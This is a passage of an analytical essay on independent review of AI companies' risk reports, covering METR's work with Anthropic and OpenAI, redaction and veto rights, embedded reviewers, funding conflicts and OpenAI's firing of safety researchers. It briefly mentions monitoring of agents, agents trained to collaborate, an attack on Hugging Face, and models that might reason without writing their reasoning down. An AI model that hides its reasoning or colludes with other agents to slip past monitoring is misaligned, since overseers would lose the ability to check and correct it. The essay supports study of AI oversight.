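An advantage of this order is that the companies cleared facts before they saw the public argument METR would build on them. It is harder for a company to remove a fact because it dislikes how METR uses it if METR hasn't written that text yet. The separation wasn't complete, because each company had a private report that would have given it some idea of METR's views.

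Any company could also leave unannounced until it approved the release of its non-public information. The private report came before that approval, so a company could in principle have read METR's findings and then left. It could have kept its own private results out, but it could not have stopped METR from publishing a report on the others. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began the process and left. If one left because its safeguards were poor, the report would give too favorable a picture of the industry.

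METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Letting companies withdraw without public notice was probably a reasonable concession to get four competitors to join a process that none of them had been through before. It is harder to justify for later rounds, when companies know what to expect. Announcing the participants at the start would make withdrawals visible, though some companies might then refuse to join.

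Companies could also ask METR to anonymize a fact instead of removing it, so readers would learn that one of the four companies had a certain problem but not which one. Anonymizing is better than redaction for someone who wants to know whether the problem exists, but it does little to help a customer choose between the companies, and it puts the other three under suspicion.

METR explicitly noted a cut or an anonymized fact only if it judged the change highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it described as subjective. It let the companies remove a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and didn't tell readers what was missing. Such cuts leave the public with less evidence than METR had, which makes a report less favorable to the companies if the missing detail supported a reassuring claim and more favorable if it supported a worrying one.

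### The unflattering claims METR left out

METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this had influenced the report. It had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

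That rule is sensible on its own, since a careful writer would cut a weakly supported and irrelevant claim whether or not it might offend anyone. But METR may not have been as strict with flattering claims, and it didn't say whether it had applied the same test to them. If a draft contained five flattering and five unflattering claims of this kind, cutting only the unflattering ones would make the companies look better, even though each cut was defensible.

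Readers probably lost more from the decision to avoid comparisons. METR had evidence on four companies at the same time, which hardly anyone else has had, and readers might reasonably want to know whose safeguards were weakest. But the companies had shared different information, so a ranking might have favored whichever one disclosed least. It could also have discouraged companies from joining again.

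A commenter on METR's announcement thought the admissions showed the limits of voluntary evaluation, because "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That is a fair description of the silent exit, but it fits less well with the fact that METR got four large companies to give up the right to approve the public report. METR evidently had some bargaining power, perhaps because a company gains little credibility from a review it controls.

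METR stood by its conclusions despite these compromises. Because it disclosed the compromises, readers know what kinds of information to look for elsewhere. A statement about redactions alone would not have covered the claims that METR chose not to make.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. That section covers the risk that models might pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during publication review. The reviewers described the minor changes they made in response to Anthropic's feedback as clarifications, small changes of wording and some improvement to their methodology.

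The lack of redactions is good news, but fairly weak evidence of openness. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. They had no raw data, staff interviews or test results of their own that Anthropic might have wanted to remove. They could also have avoided the most sensitive details while writing.

A veto can affect a text even if the developer never uses it. Suppose a review has nine findings that the developer will accept and a tenth that it will dislike, and the reviewers think there is a 20% chance that the developer will veto the whole review because of the tenth. If they include the tenth, they have an 80% chance of publishing ten findings, which averages out to eight. If they leave it out, they publish nine. Reviewers who want the public to learn as much as possible would therefore leave it out.

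Now suppose the developer can only redact the tenth finding, again with a 20% chance that it will. If the reviewers include the finding, they publish 9.8 findings on average, so they have no reason to leave it out. A veto therefore distorts a review more than a right to redact does, because under a veto one awkward finding puts all the others at risk.

Reviewers also have more reason to risk a veto when a finding is important. If the tenth finding were worth as much to the public as the other nine together, the reviewers should include it unless they thought a veto more likely than not. A veto right may therefore suppress moderate criticism more than serious warnings, unless the developer is also much more likely to veto a serious warning. Much of a review of a risk report is moderate criticism, such as that a conclusion is slightly too confident or that a test measures the wrong thing.

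There is no direct evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues held anything back. A veto would have embarrassed Anthropic, because the company had announced five days earlier that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had also gone through publication review before and still published serious criticism, keeping several significant objections in its review of the Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026). But Anthropic had just begun giving a METR team nearly the same access as its own employees, so METR had more to lose from a dispute than a single review.

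The statement that no conclusions changed covers only the period after Anthropic received the draft. Reviewers could deposit their draft with a trusted third party before the developer sees it, then publish a list of later changes so that readers can check the effect of publication review more precisely. METR did this less formally in 2025 when it reported the number of issues in an earlier draft of its pilot review. Neither approach would reveal a criticism that reviewers had decided not to write down, and the developer would have to give up its veto to remove that uncertainty.

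### Reading a redaction summary statement

METR reported what happened to the October review in the redaction summary statement at its head. Its notices on three reports of 2026 are not equally informative:

| Report | Developer's rights, according to the notice | Cuts, according to the notice |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report* (May) | None listed; METR explained them in a footnote | No important information missing beyond what the text mentions |
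| Misalignment review (October) | Veto over publication, and redaction of any part | None, and no change to the conclusions |
| Automated research review (November) | Redaction of any non-public information | The text describes every cut that was important to the conclusions |

METR could have printed the same notice in May whether the companies had cut nothing or fifty details that it thought unimportant. The notice and the footnote also set slightly different standards. The notice refers to information "important to our conclusions", while the footnote refers to redactions that were "highly relevant". A reader who took the notice to cover everything important might expect METR to mention more than it had decided to.

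METR calls a statement "qualified" if it warns readers of an important gap. The warning is useful only if the reviewer is willing to give it. If a reviewer never does, readers can't easily tell whether the companies it works with are very open or its threshold for an important gap is too high. They would learn more if the reviewer always listed the developer's rights, the number of redactions and the general subject of each, and then said how important it thought they were.

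Even a very detailed statement can cover only information that reached the reviewer. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests for information in METR's November assessment. A developer that declines a request doesn't need to redact that information later. Similarly, if a company won't let reviewers interview the engineer who ran a test, anything the engineer would have told them stays out of the review without being redacted.

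Jurkovic and colleagues dealt with this by putting a separate notice on scope and access above the one on redactions. The two are best read together, because Anthropic removed nothing but had given the reviewers only one document. A notice on access could also list the people and subjects the company had placed off limits, so readers could tell whether the reviewers didn't want a particular interview or couldn't get it.

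### METR's policy of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, METR published its approach to risk assessment, which it presents as its current principles for working with AI companies. It cited the policy in the notices on both of its November reports about Anthropic. Under the terms given there, the company could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

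The policy therefore leaves the developer in control of its secrets but lets the reviewer tell readers about the effects of that control. This is better than redaction without notice, because the developer can't stop METR from revealing that something was cut. The policy doesn't require METR to describe the redactions, but in November METR described every one that was important to its conclusions, partly in the table of evidence in its assessment of research at Anthropic.

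A reviewer's right to describe what a developer cut from a report is less useful if the description would reveal the secret. Suppose a developer removes the test scores of an unreleased model. If the reviewer writes that the scores belong to a model stronger than any on sale, readers learn that such a model exists. But readers can't judge how much the cut matters if they are told only that the developer removed "some performance data". The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing on the wording of general categories for cuts before the review begins, when neither side knows which cuts will be embarrassing.

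These terms also set no limit on how much a developer may remove. A company could cut all the evidence behind a conclusion, and the reviewer would still have the right to publish the conclusion and tell readers about the cuts. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions under the November arrangement, while Anthropic kept control of the evidence. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, a concern that telling readers about the cuts would not resolve.

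The policy binds only METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early discussions with several other organizations in October, including Hugging Face. Each organization would have to secure similar rights in its own agreement. If only some reviewers insist on disclosing redactions, a developer with something to hide has a reason to choose one that doesn't. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they expected different terms to govern METR's future work, but a developer can refuse those terms as long as reviews remain voluntary.

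## Reviewers working inside the company with employee-like access

On October 15, 2026, the day after METR published its policy, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. In September, the company had promised stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic gave METR's six-member team company hardware, a place to work, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The team may publish analyses of how risky the company's models are, what incidents have occurred and how its safeguards work in practice.

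Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. This may matter as much as the computer access, because an employee who isn't sure what an outsider is allowed to hear will usually say nothing.

### What stays closed

Anthropic withholds a few categories of information that it defined beforehand, such as customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege, and the architecture (internal design) of its models.

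Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its rivals and could leak something by accident. It thinks such details are especially likely to leak and usually have little to do with risk. If they turn out to be relevant, it can share them after explicit internal approval.

That exception could be important. METR relied on information about architecture when it found that the most capable models of early 2026 could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. If a later Claude model could reason silently, the six would need to know, but they might not know enough about its design to ask.

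The other two exclusions are easier to justify, though they also limit what the team can learn. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations, but those conversations would contain much of the evidence of real misuse, so the team may have to rely on figures that Anthropic compiles. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often run the internal investigation, and privilege could then cover the frankest account of what went wrong. The team could still question the engineers, because privilege normally protects what people told the lawyers and not the underlying facts.

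Only the six METR reviewers have this access. Their contract separates them from METR's other staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes it harder for Anthropic's secrets to reach a rival through METR, but it also prevents the six from showing a puzzling result to a colleague who has seen something similar at another company.

### What Anthropic may remove

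Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators. For a narrow study, Anthropic decides what the evaluator needs to see and must approve the text before publication. For a broader study, the evaluator can publish without approval. Anthropic can still have certain categories of information removed, but the evaluator may say publicly whether the removals were justified. METR has the highest level, which combines employee-like access with roughly the publication rights of a broader study.

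Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that the company would not be able to silence its outside reviewers, which is true of a whole report but not of individual passages. Anthropic can cut passages where METR reproduces confidential intellectual property, for example, and it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of the removable categories. It could therefore interpret a narrow category broadly to remove passages it wants cut.

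METR is protected by being able to say that a cut was unjustified and to describe the access it actually received. The right to call a cut unjustified goes further than the rights METR listed in its November notices. If a reviewer can only report that a cut was made, readers have to guess whether it was reasonable.

### SecureBio and Accenture

The other evaluators have less access than METR and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic describes those partnerships as being at an early stage.

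| | METR | SecureBio | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's overall risk, incidents and safeguards | The chemical and biological weapons section of the risk report | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | In its first review, the unredacted report, 110 more pages and written answers | More limited than METR's as of October 2026 |
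| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove set categories of information | In its first review, Anthropic could veto or redact | More limited than METR's as of October 2026 |

SecureBio published its first review in July 2026, on the February edition of the risk report. Over two months, Anthropic answered more than 70 of its follow-up questions, while METR asked about a little over two dozen points in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. So a reviewer can examine at least a single subject in considerable depth without working inside the company. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's ratings of the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, which were very low but not negligible for known weapons and low with substantial uncertainty for new ones. It is now reviewing the same section of the August edition, and 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic will consider giving it wider access after that.

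In September, Anthropic presented its partnership with Accenture as a step toward placing evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, though it noted that many details remained open. By the second announcement, a month later, only METR had that kind of access.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that when Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Neither exists yet. Accenture is so large that one client's fees may not create the financial dependence that Anthropic says evaluators should avoid. But the people who do the work belong to Faculty, a much smaller specialist business, and their jobs could depend on Anthropic far more than Accenture's profits do.

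METR is in a stronger position because it would keep its income if its relationship with Anthropic broke down, though it would lose its access. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic is discussing with METR and other nonprofits whether they could pay for some of the embedded work themselves.

### Eleven weeks on research speed

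On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to almost 140 person-days, compared with 18 at OpenAI's offices during the Hugging Face investigation. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

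The assessment isn't a full test of the October terms. About nine of the eleven weeks came before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the result, not just information in certain categories. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models.

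METR did get a great deal of data, through access it called unprecedented. It held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed employee surveys, staffing figures and records of how much the company used AI. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also lists measurements from pretraining (the first stage of training, on a huge body of text) and from reinforcement learning (later training that rewards good results). Anthropic supplied figures for the computing power spent on training in each area, the test scores of internal models, its own analyses of the speedup and forecasts for a future model.

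### How fast, and how much of it is due to AI

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how far it applies to messier work.

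METR's main estimate of 1.9 came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. An estimate of 1.9 means, for example, that a company's best models used to gain 10 points a year on such a scale and now gain 19.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is probably too low. Which explanation is right matters more than the width of any one confidence interval, because an interval measures only the uncertainty that remains if the method is right.

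METR also had to work out what caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

On the simplest reading of the 80% figure, if Anthropic's pace doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace, and the company would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If the true speedup is only 1.3, AI added about 0.24 times the old pace, and if it is 3, AI added 1.6 times. AI's contribution could therefore fall anywhere in that range even if METR's 80% is exactly right, and METR called the 80% substantially uncertain too.

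Little of this reached the wider public. An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a fair summary, but it leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the possibility that the figure is 1.3 times.

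### The evidence Anthropic removed

How much readers lost when Anthropic removed most of METR's most informative evidence depends on the conclusion.

Readers can check at least part of the estimate of speed, because many benchmark scores are public and METR could discuss the index. They have much less information about what happens next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further over the following year. A bottleneck might be a shortage of chips, or experiments that take just as long to run however quickly an AI designs them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks. METR may have examined the likely ones closely and found plenty of room for further acceleration, or the data may have been too poor to show where the limits were. The first would be much more alarming, but readers can't tell from the conclusion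 which is closer to the truth.

This part matters most for Anthropic's threat model about accelerating research. A company that has doubled its pace and is about to hit a limit is in a different position from one that could double it again.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR had seen the hidden evidence when it wrote that the true figure might be 1.3 or 3, so its published range should already reflect that evidence. A reader who raises METR's estimate because of the redactions is counting the same evidence twice.

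The redactions matter more because, as METR acknowledged, much of the removed evidence was ambiguous. Another group of experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data, so readers depend on the judgment of the people who saw it.

Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could help other AI developers move faster, is at least consistent with METR's findings. If the company really has doubled its pace, a description of how it did so would be very useful to a rival. However, the same reason would apply to almost any informative fact about how the company does research, so Anthropic could publish less about the danger of automating its research as it gets better at doing so.

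### The request from Parliament

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete version of METR's report by December 4. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic could instead explain each cut individually.

Anthropic did neither. White refused on the company's behalf on the day of the deadline, giving one reason for all the redactions, that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White also told the committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious.

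Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for the report in confidence by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would keep it private. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with one another ahead of public safety.

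The narrower request is much harder to refuse. Anthropic's concern is what rivals would learn, and they would learn nothing from a report that stayed confidential. Anthropic has also accepted in principle that outsiders can read this material safely, since it let METR's staff read it. It could reply that METR has procedures for guarding secrets and a contract that Anthropic can enforce, while a committee of politicians has neither. That would justify strict conditions, such as letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room without taking copies.

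Even the full text might not be enough for the committee. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the evidence, could question the people who produced it, and still weren't sure how to interpret parts of it. Members of Parliament would probably learn more if Anthropic also released METR from its duty of confidentiality for a private briefing, where they could ask which of the missing findings most influenced METR's judgment and why.

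### What closeness gains and what it may cost

The strongest evidence for the value of working inside a company is that it can change the minds of well-informed people. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked on the OpenAI investigation, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The scores of unreleased models made it much harder to argue, as one could from public models alone, that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos. They also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

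Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised, since Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in a system card six weeks earlier. But that was the company's own figure, and METR's contribution was partly that outsiders had looked at the internal data and reached a similar view.

Reviewers who work beside a company's staff for months risk coming to think like them, even if everyone involved is honest. They hear the company's explanations first, often from people they like, and may stop noticing assumptions that everyone around them shares. They also know that they could lose their access if they write a hostile report.

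METR's assessment is a poor test of whether that has happened, because METR didn't have to tell Anthropic anything unwelcome. Anthropic broadly agreed with the result, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling since September for companies to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The companion review was slightly less comfortable for Anthropic, since METR found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed a warning threshold. A better test would be a finding that Anthropic disputes, such as that the company broke one of its own safety commitments.

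春夏冬 reports that Anthropic models the arrangement on bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison supports giving reviewers access, because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider could learn from its published accounts. It is less reassuring about independence. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't send them away, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order the company to do anything. Much of the examiners' work is secret, which is tolerable partly because the authority reads their findings and can act on them. METR's main power is to publish, so every redaction reduces its influence.

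Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with METR's level of access, each publishing its own analysis. That would make the reviews more independent and also help with the redactions. If two teams separately studied the same secret evidence and both estimated a speedup of about two, readers would have less reason to worry about either team's judgment. If one team estimated 1.3 and the other 3, readers would learn how much the estimate depends on the reviewer. The teams would have to reach their estimates before comparing notes, and preferably choose their own interviews, because two teams that rely on the same few Anthropic employees could easily make the same mistake.

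## Publishing disagreement and the pressures against it

On May 8, 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. In the report, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion but wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

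### What METR objected to

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the model was not close to automating AI research. The company used AI research, the field it understood best, as an early proxy for other fields, and concluded that the risk from automated research was very low in every field.

The evidence about entry-level researchers came mainly from the survey of 16 employees, which METR thought could not rule out the dangerous ability. METR also wanted an explicit argument for the proxy, because AI might automate some kinds of weapons research before AI research, and a test of AI research would then give no warning. METR thought Anthropic's assumption was likely correct, but suggested supporting it by comparing models with human experts in several fields. It had not investigated the question deeply because it lacked expertise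 in areas like biological weapons and cybersecurity.

Another objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could speed up enormously even with people still choosing the direction of the research. This objection has held up well, since METR estimated six months later that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the kind of acceleration the February argument had left out.

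METR rated the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether it agreed:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

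METR agreed with the last claim mostly because of its own tests and the model's months of public use. Anthropic had also privately shared results from a benchmark index, an analysis of how its staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. These lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not by enough on their own for METR to agree with the claim.

METR calls an issue "critical" if it would make the reviewers significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It found no critical issues, but said that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some issues critical. In February, Anthropic could not have cited the months of public use, because they had not happened yet.

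### Conclusion, reasoning and disclosure

A reviewer can think that a developer has the level of risk wrong, that its argument doesn't support its conclusion, or that it has told readers too little or described its evidence misleadingly. The developer has to do something different about each:

| Disagreement about | METR's original May review | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | None | Change the rating or reduce the risk |
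| The reasoning | The survey was too weak, and the argument ignored partial automation | Gather better evidence or claim less |
| The disclosure | Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | Correct the text |

A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it, because the reviewer may have other evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model could automate dangerous research. If a survey result like Anthropic's is twice as likely when the model can't do this as when it can, the chance falls to about 11%. Suppose the public has also used the model for months without any credible report of such automation, and that this is ten times as likely when the model can't do it as when it can. The chance then falls further, to about 1%. The reviewer can now honestly call the ability very unlikely while saying that the survey did little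 to show it.

A bad argument for a true conclusion still matters because the developer may use it again. METR noted that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that already existed. When a company first deploys a new model, it doesn't yet have months of uneventful public use to make up for a weak survey.

A reviewer's agreement with a conclusion is also only as reliable as the facts behind that conclusion. In July, SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's February ratings of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The next month, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported. Anthropic's original report had not considered the platforms where contractors talked to Claude with the filters off.

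METR's disclosure rating covers only whether the developer explained its evidence clearly and whether sharing a little more would resolve any ambiguity. Anthropic's argument relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring, and METR did not review whether the company was right to withhold it. METR's rating of "sufficient" therefore did not mean that an outsider could check the conclusion.

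### The two versions and Anthropic's response

METR started its review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and finished two versions of the review on April 27. The original covered the report as it then stood, and the updated version accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

METR's original review listed five significant issues and four minor ones, and the updated version listed four significant and three minor. METR removed its objections to the miscounted survey answer and the missing word "modest" because it expected Anthropic to correct both. It kept its objections to the survey's design, the proxy and the focus on full automation.

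The original summary reports a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but the updated summary says METR had no issues with it. Someone who read only the updated summary would not learn that Anthropic had miscounted. METR (2026) recommended the original version and promised another update if Anthropic's corrections differed in ways that materially affected METR's opinions.

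METR also recommended changes to future surveys, such as more participants, neutral wording and a "very unlikely" answer, defined as a chance below 1%. It suggested that Anthropic also track earlier signs of acceleration, including the efficiency of its algorithms and its research spending.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed a veto.

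METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism. Anthropic let it review two sections of the August report and embedded six METR staff in the company. But METR had agreed that the risk was very low, so Anthropic could tolerate the criticism fairly easily. A reviewer's conclusion that a model was too dangerous to deploy would test that tolerance much more.

### The next invitation

Reviewers need a developer's permission to see most of the important information. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, quotes METR saying it had piloted informal evaluations with companies but did not yet have formal arrangements and commitments of access. METR now has more detailed agreements, but developers can still refuse to sign new ones.

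Outside reviewers have a reason to protect their relationship with an AI company, because the company may share little with outsiders it hasn't invited. On August 10, 2026, Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI about the summer's security incidents and asked it to release logs. OpenAI replied on August 31. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said the company had failed to release the logs. By then, METR's team had received more than a thousand transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face, though on OpenAI's terms.

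METR has acknowledged that its relationships with companies influenced its *Frontier Risk Report*, which left out some unflattering claims that had weak support. The May review shows that this pressure doesn't prevent all criticism, but the pressure might affect how serious an issue must be before a reviewer calls it "significant", or how long the reviewer argues about the issue before dropping it.

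There is no prominent case of a reviewer quitting an AI risk review in protest or publishing one over a developer's objections. Reviewers and developers may usually settle their disputes, or reviewers who quit may keep quiet, possibly because confidentiality agreements prevent them from explaining why. AI risk reviewers have no equivalent of the statement some financial auditors must make when they resign.

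### Free credits, fees and donations

METR is funded by donations and a small amount of income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but it makes significant use of free access to their models. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose, in its assessments of companies, any that remain.

METR's founder, writing online as elizabethbarnes, said the organization was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". For example, several developers gave METR free access for general research even when it was not evaluating their models. Free use during a review is hard to avoid, since the reviewer has to run the model. Free use between reviews is more like a gift, and losing it would damage projects unrelated to the developer's risk report. Replacing it could be expensive, since METR's team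 needed roughly $400,000 of free usage for six days at OpenAI.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder previously said it was open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit would have allowed people with shares in the companies under review to provide almost half of METR's budget. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction.

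Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends a different approach. Apollo, which also evaluates AI models, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price because it thinks evaluation should become a functioning industry like larger, established ones. It refuses payment that depends on the result, accepts no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

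Apollo's rule against separate grants might exclude the free research access that METR accepts, depending on whether Apollo counts model credits as a grant. METR's rules would exclude Apollo's fees. Neither set of rules removes the main problem, which is that a paid reviewer has a reason to want next year's contract even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, and a reviewer who takes no fee still wants next year's access.

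Donors can also put pressure on reviewers. People who give money because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more excited by evidence of danger than by a finding that a model is harmless, which could bias reviewers toward reporting danger. METR's agreement that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low is some evidence against this bias, but readers still have reason to watch for it, as well as for bias toward developers.

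### Colleagues, future employers and voluntary disclosure

METR's founder also wrote that METR needs people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and that the companies' rapidly rising pay makes these people hard to recruit. A researcher who might later apply to a developer has a personal reason not to embarrass it. Apollo's rule on financial interests covers someone who owns shares in a company, but as worded it doesn't clearly cover someone who hopes to work there.

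People move in both directions between AI companies and the organizations that review them. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. This helps because someone who has done outside reviews knows which records a reviewer will need and why a vague answer is useless. The risk is that a small group of friends and former colleagues ends up reviewing one another's work.

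Reviewers may also hold back because developers disclose so much voluntarily. METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic had given it details of the follow-up with the five optimistic employees. A company that published a vaguer report and refused to answer questions would have faced fewer specific criticisms. If the public compares companies by the number of faults reviewers find, the most open company may look worst.

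Reviewers have reason to credit a developer for the evidence it volunteers and to treat secrecy as a fault, but not to soften their criticism in return. A developer that shares evidence on the understanding that nobody will criticize it gets the credibility of an outside review without much of the risk.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not say what they had shared, and the reports did not identify the organization.

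The three were Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni had also been involved. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct the company considered normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, its employees could only guess what was allowed.

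Korbak gave a more specific account on X, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). He said he had heard that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but got no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

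OpenAI disputed this. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that the three had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the former employees also worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, and that the company denied it would.

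The two accounts conflict about motive but could share some facts. Someone whose job is to talk to METR could still send it something that company policy did not allow. A company could also start enforcing a long-ignored rule because it disliked what a reviewer had learned. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what the three shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated similar conduct before. It is also unclear whether METR was the organization in the *Journal*'s report.

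Even if OpenAI was right about all three, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with reviewers. METR learned that OpenAI had trained some agents to collaborate only because a researcher there mentioned it. An employee who isn't sure of the rules may now decide not to risk such a remark.

On October 22, after the dismissals, METR announced the results of the three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. This is only modest evidence that the company still tolerated outside scrutiny, because much of the work may have taken place before the dispute became public.

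### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report serious problems, but they are poorly suited to everyday conversations with a reviewer. US laws generally cover people who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, and often those who report it inside the company. California's 2025 law on advanced AI also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the danger, but not reports to a private reviewer such as METR.

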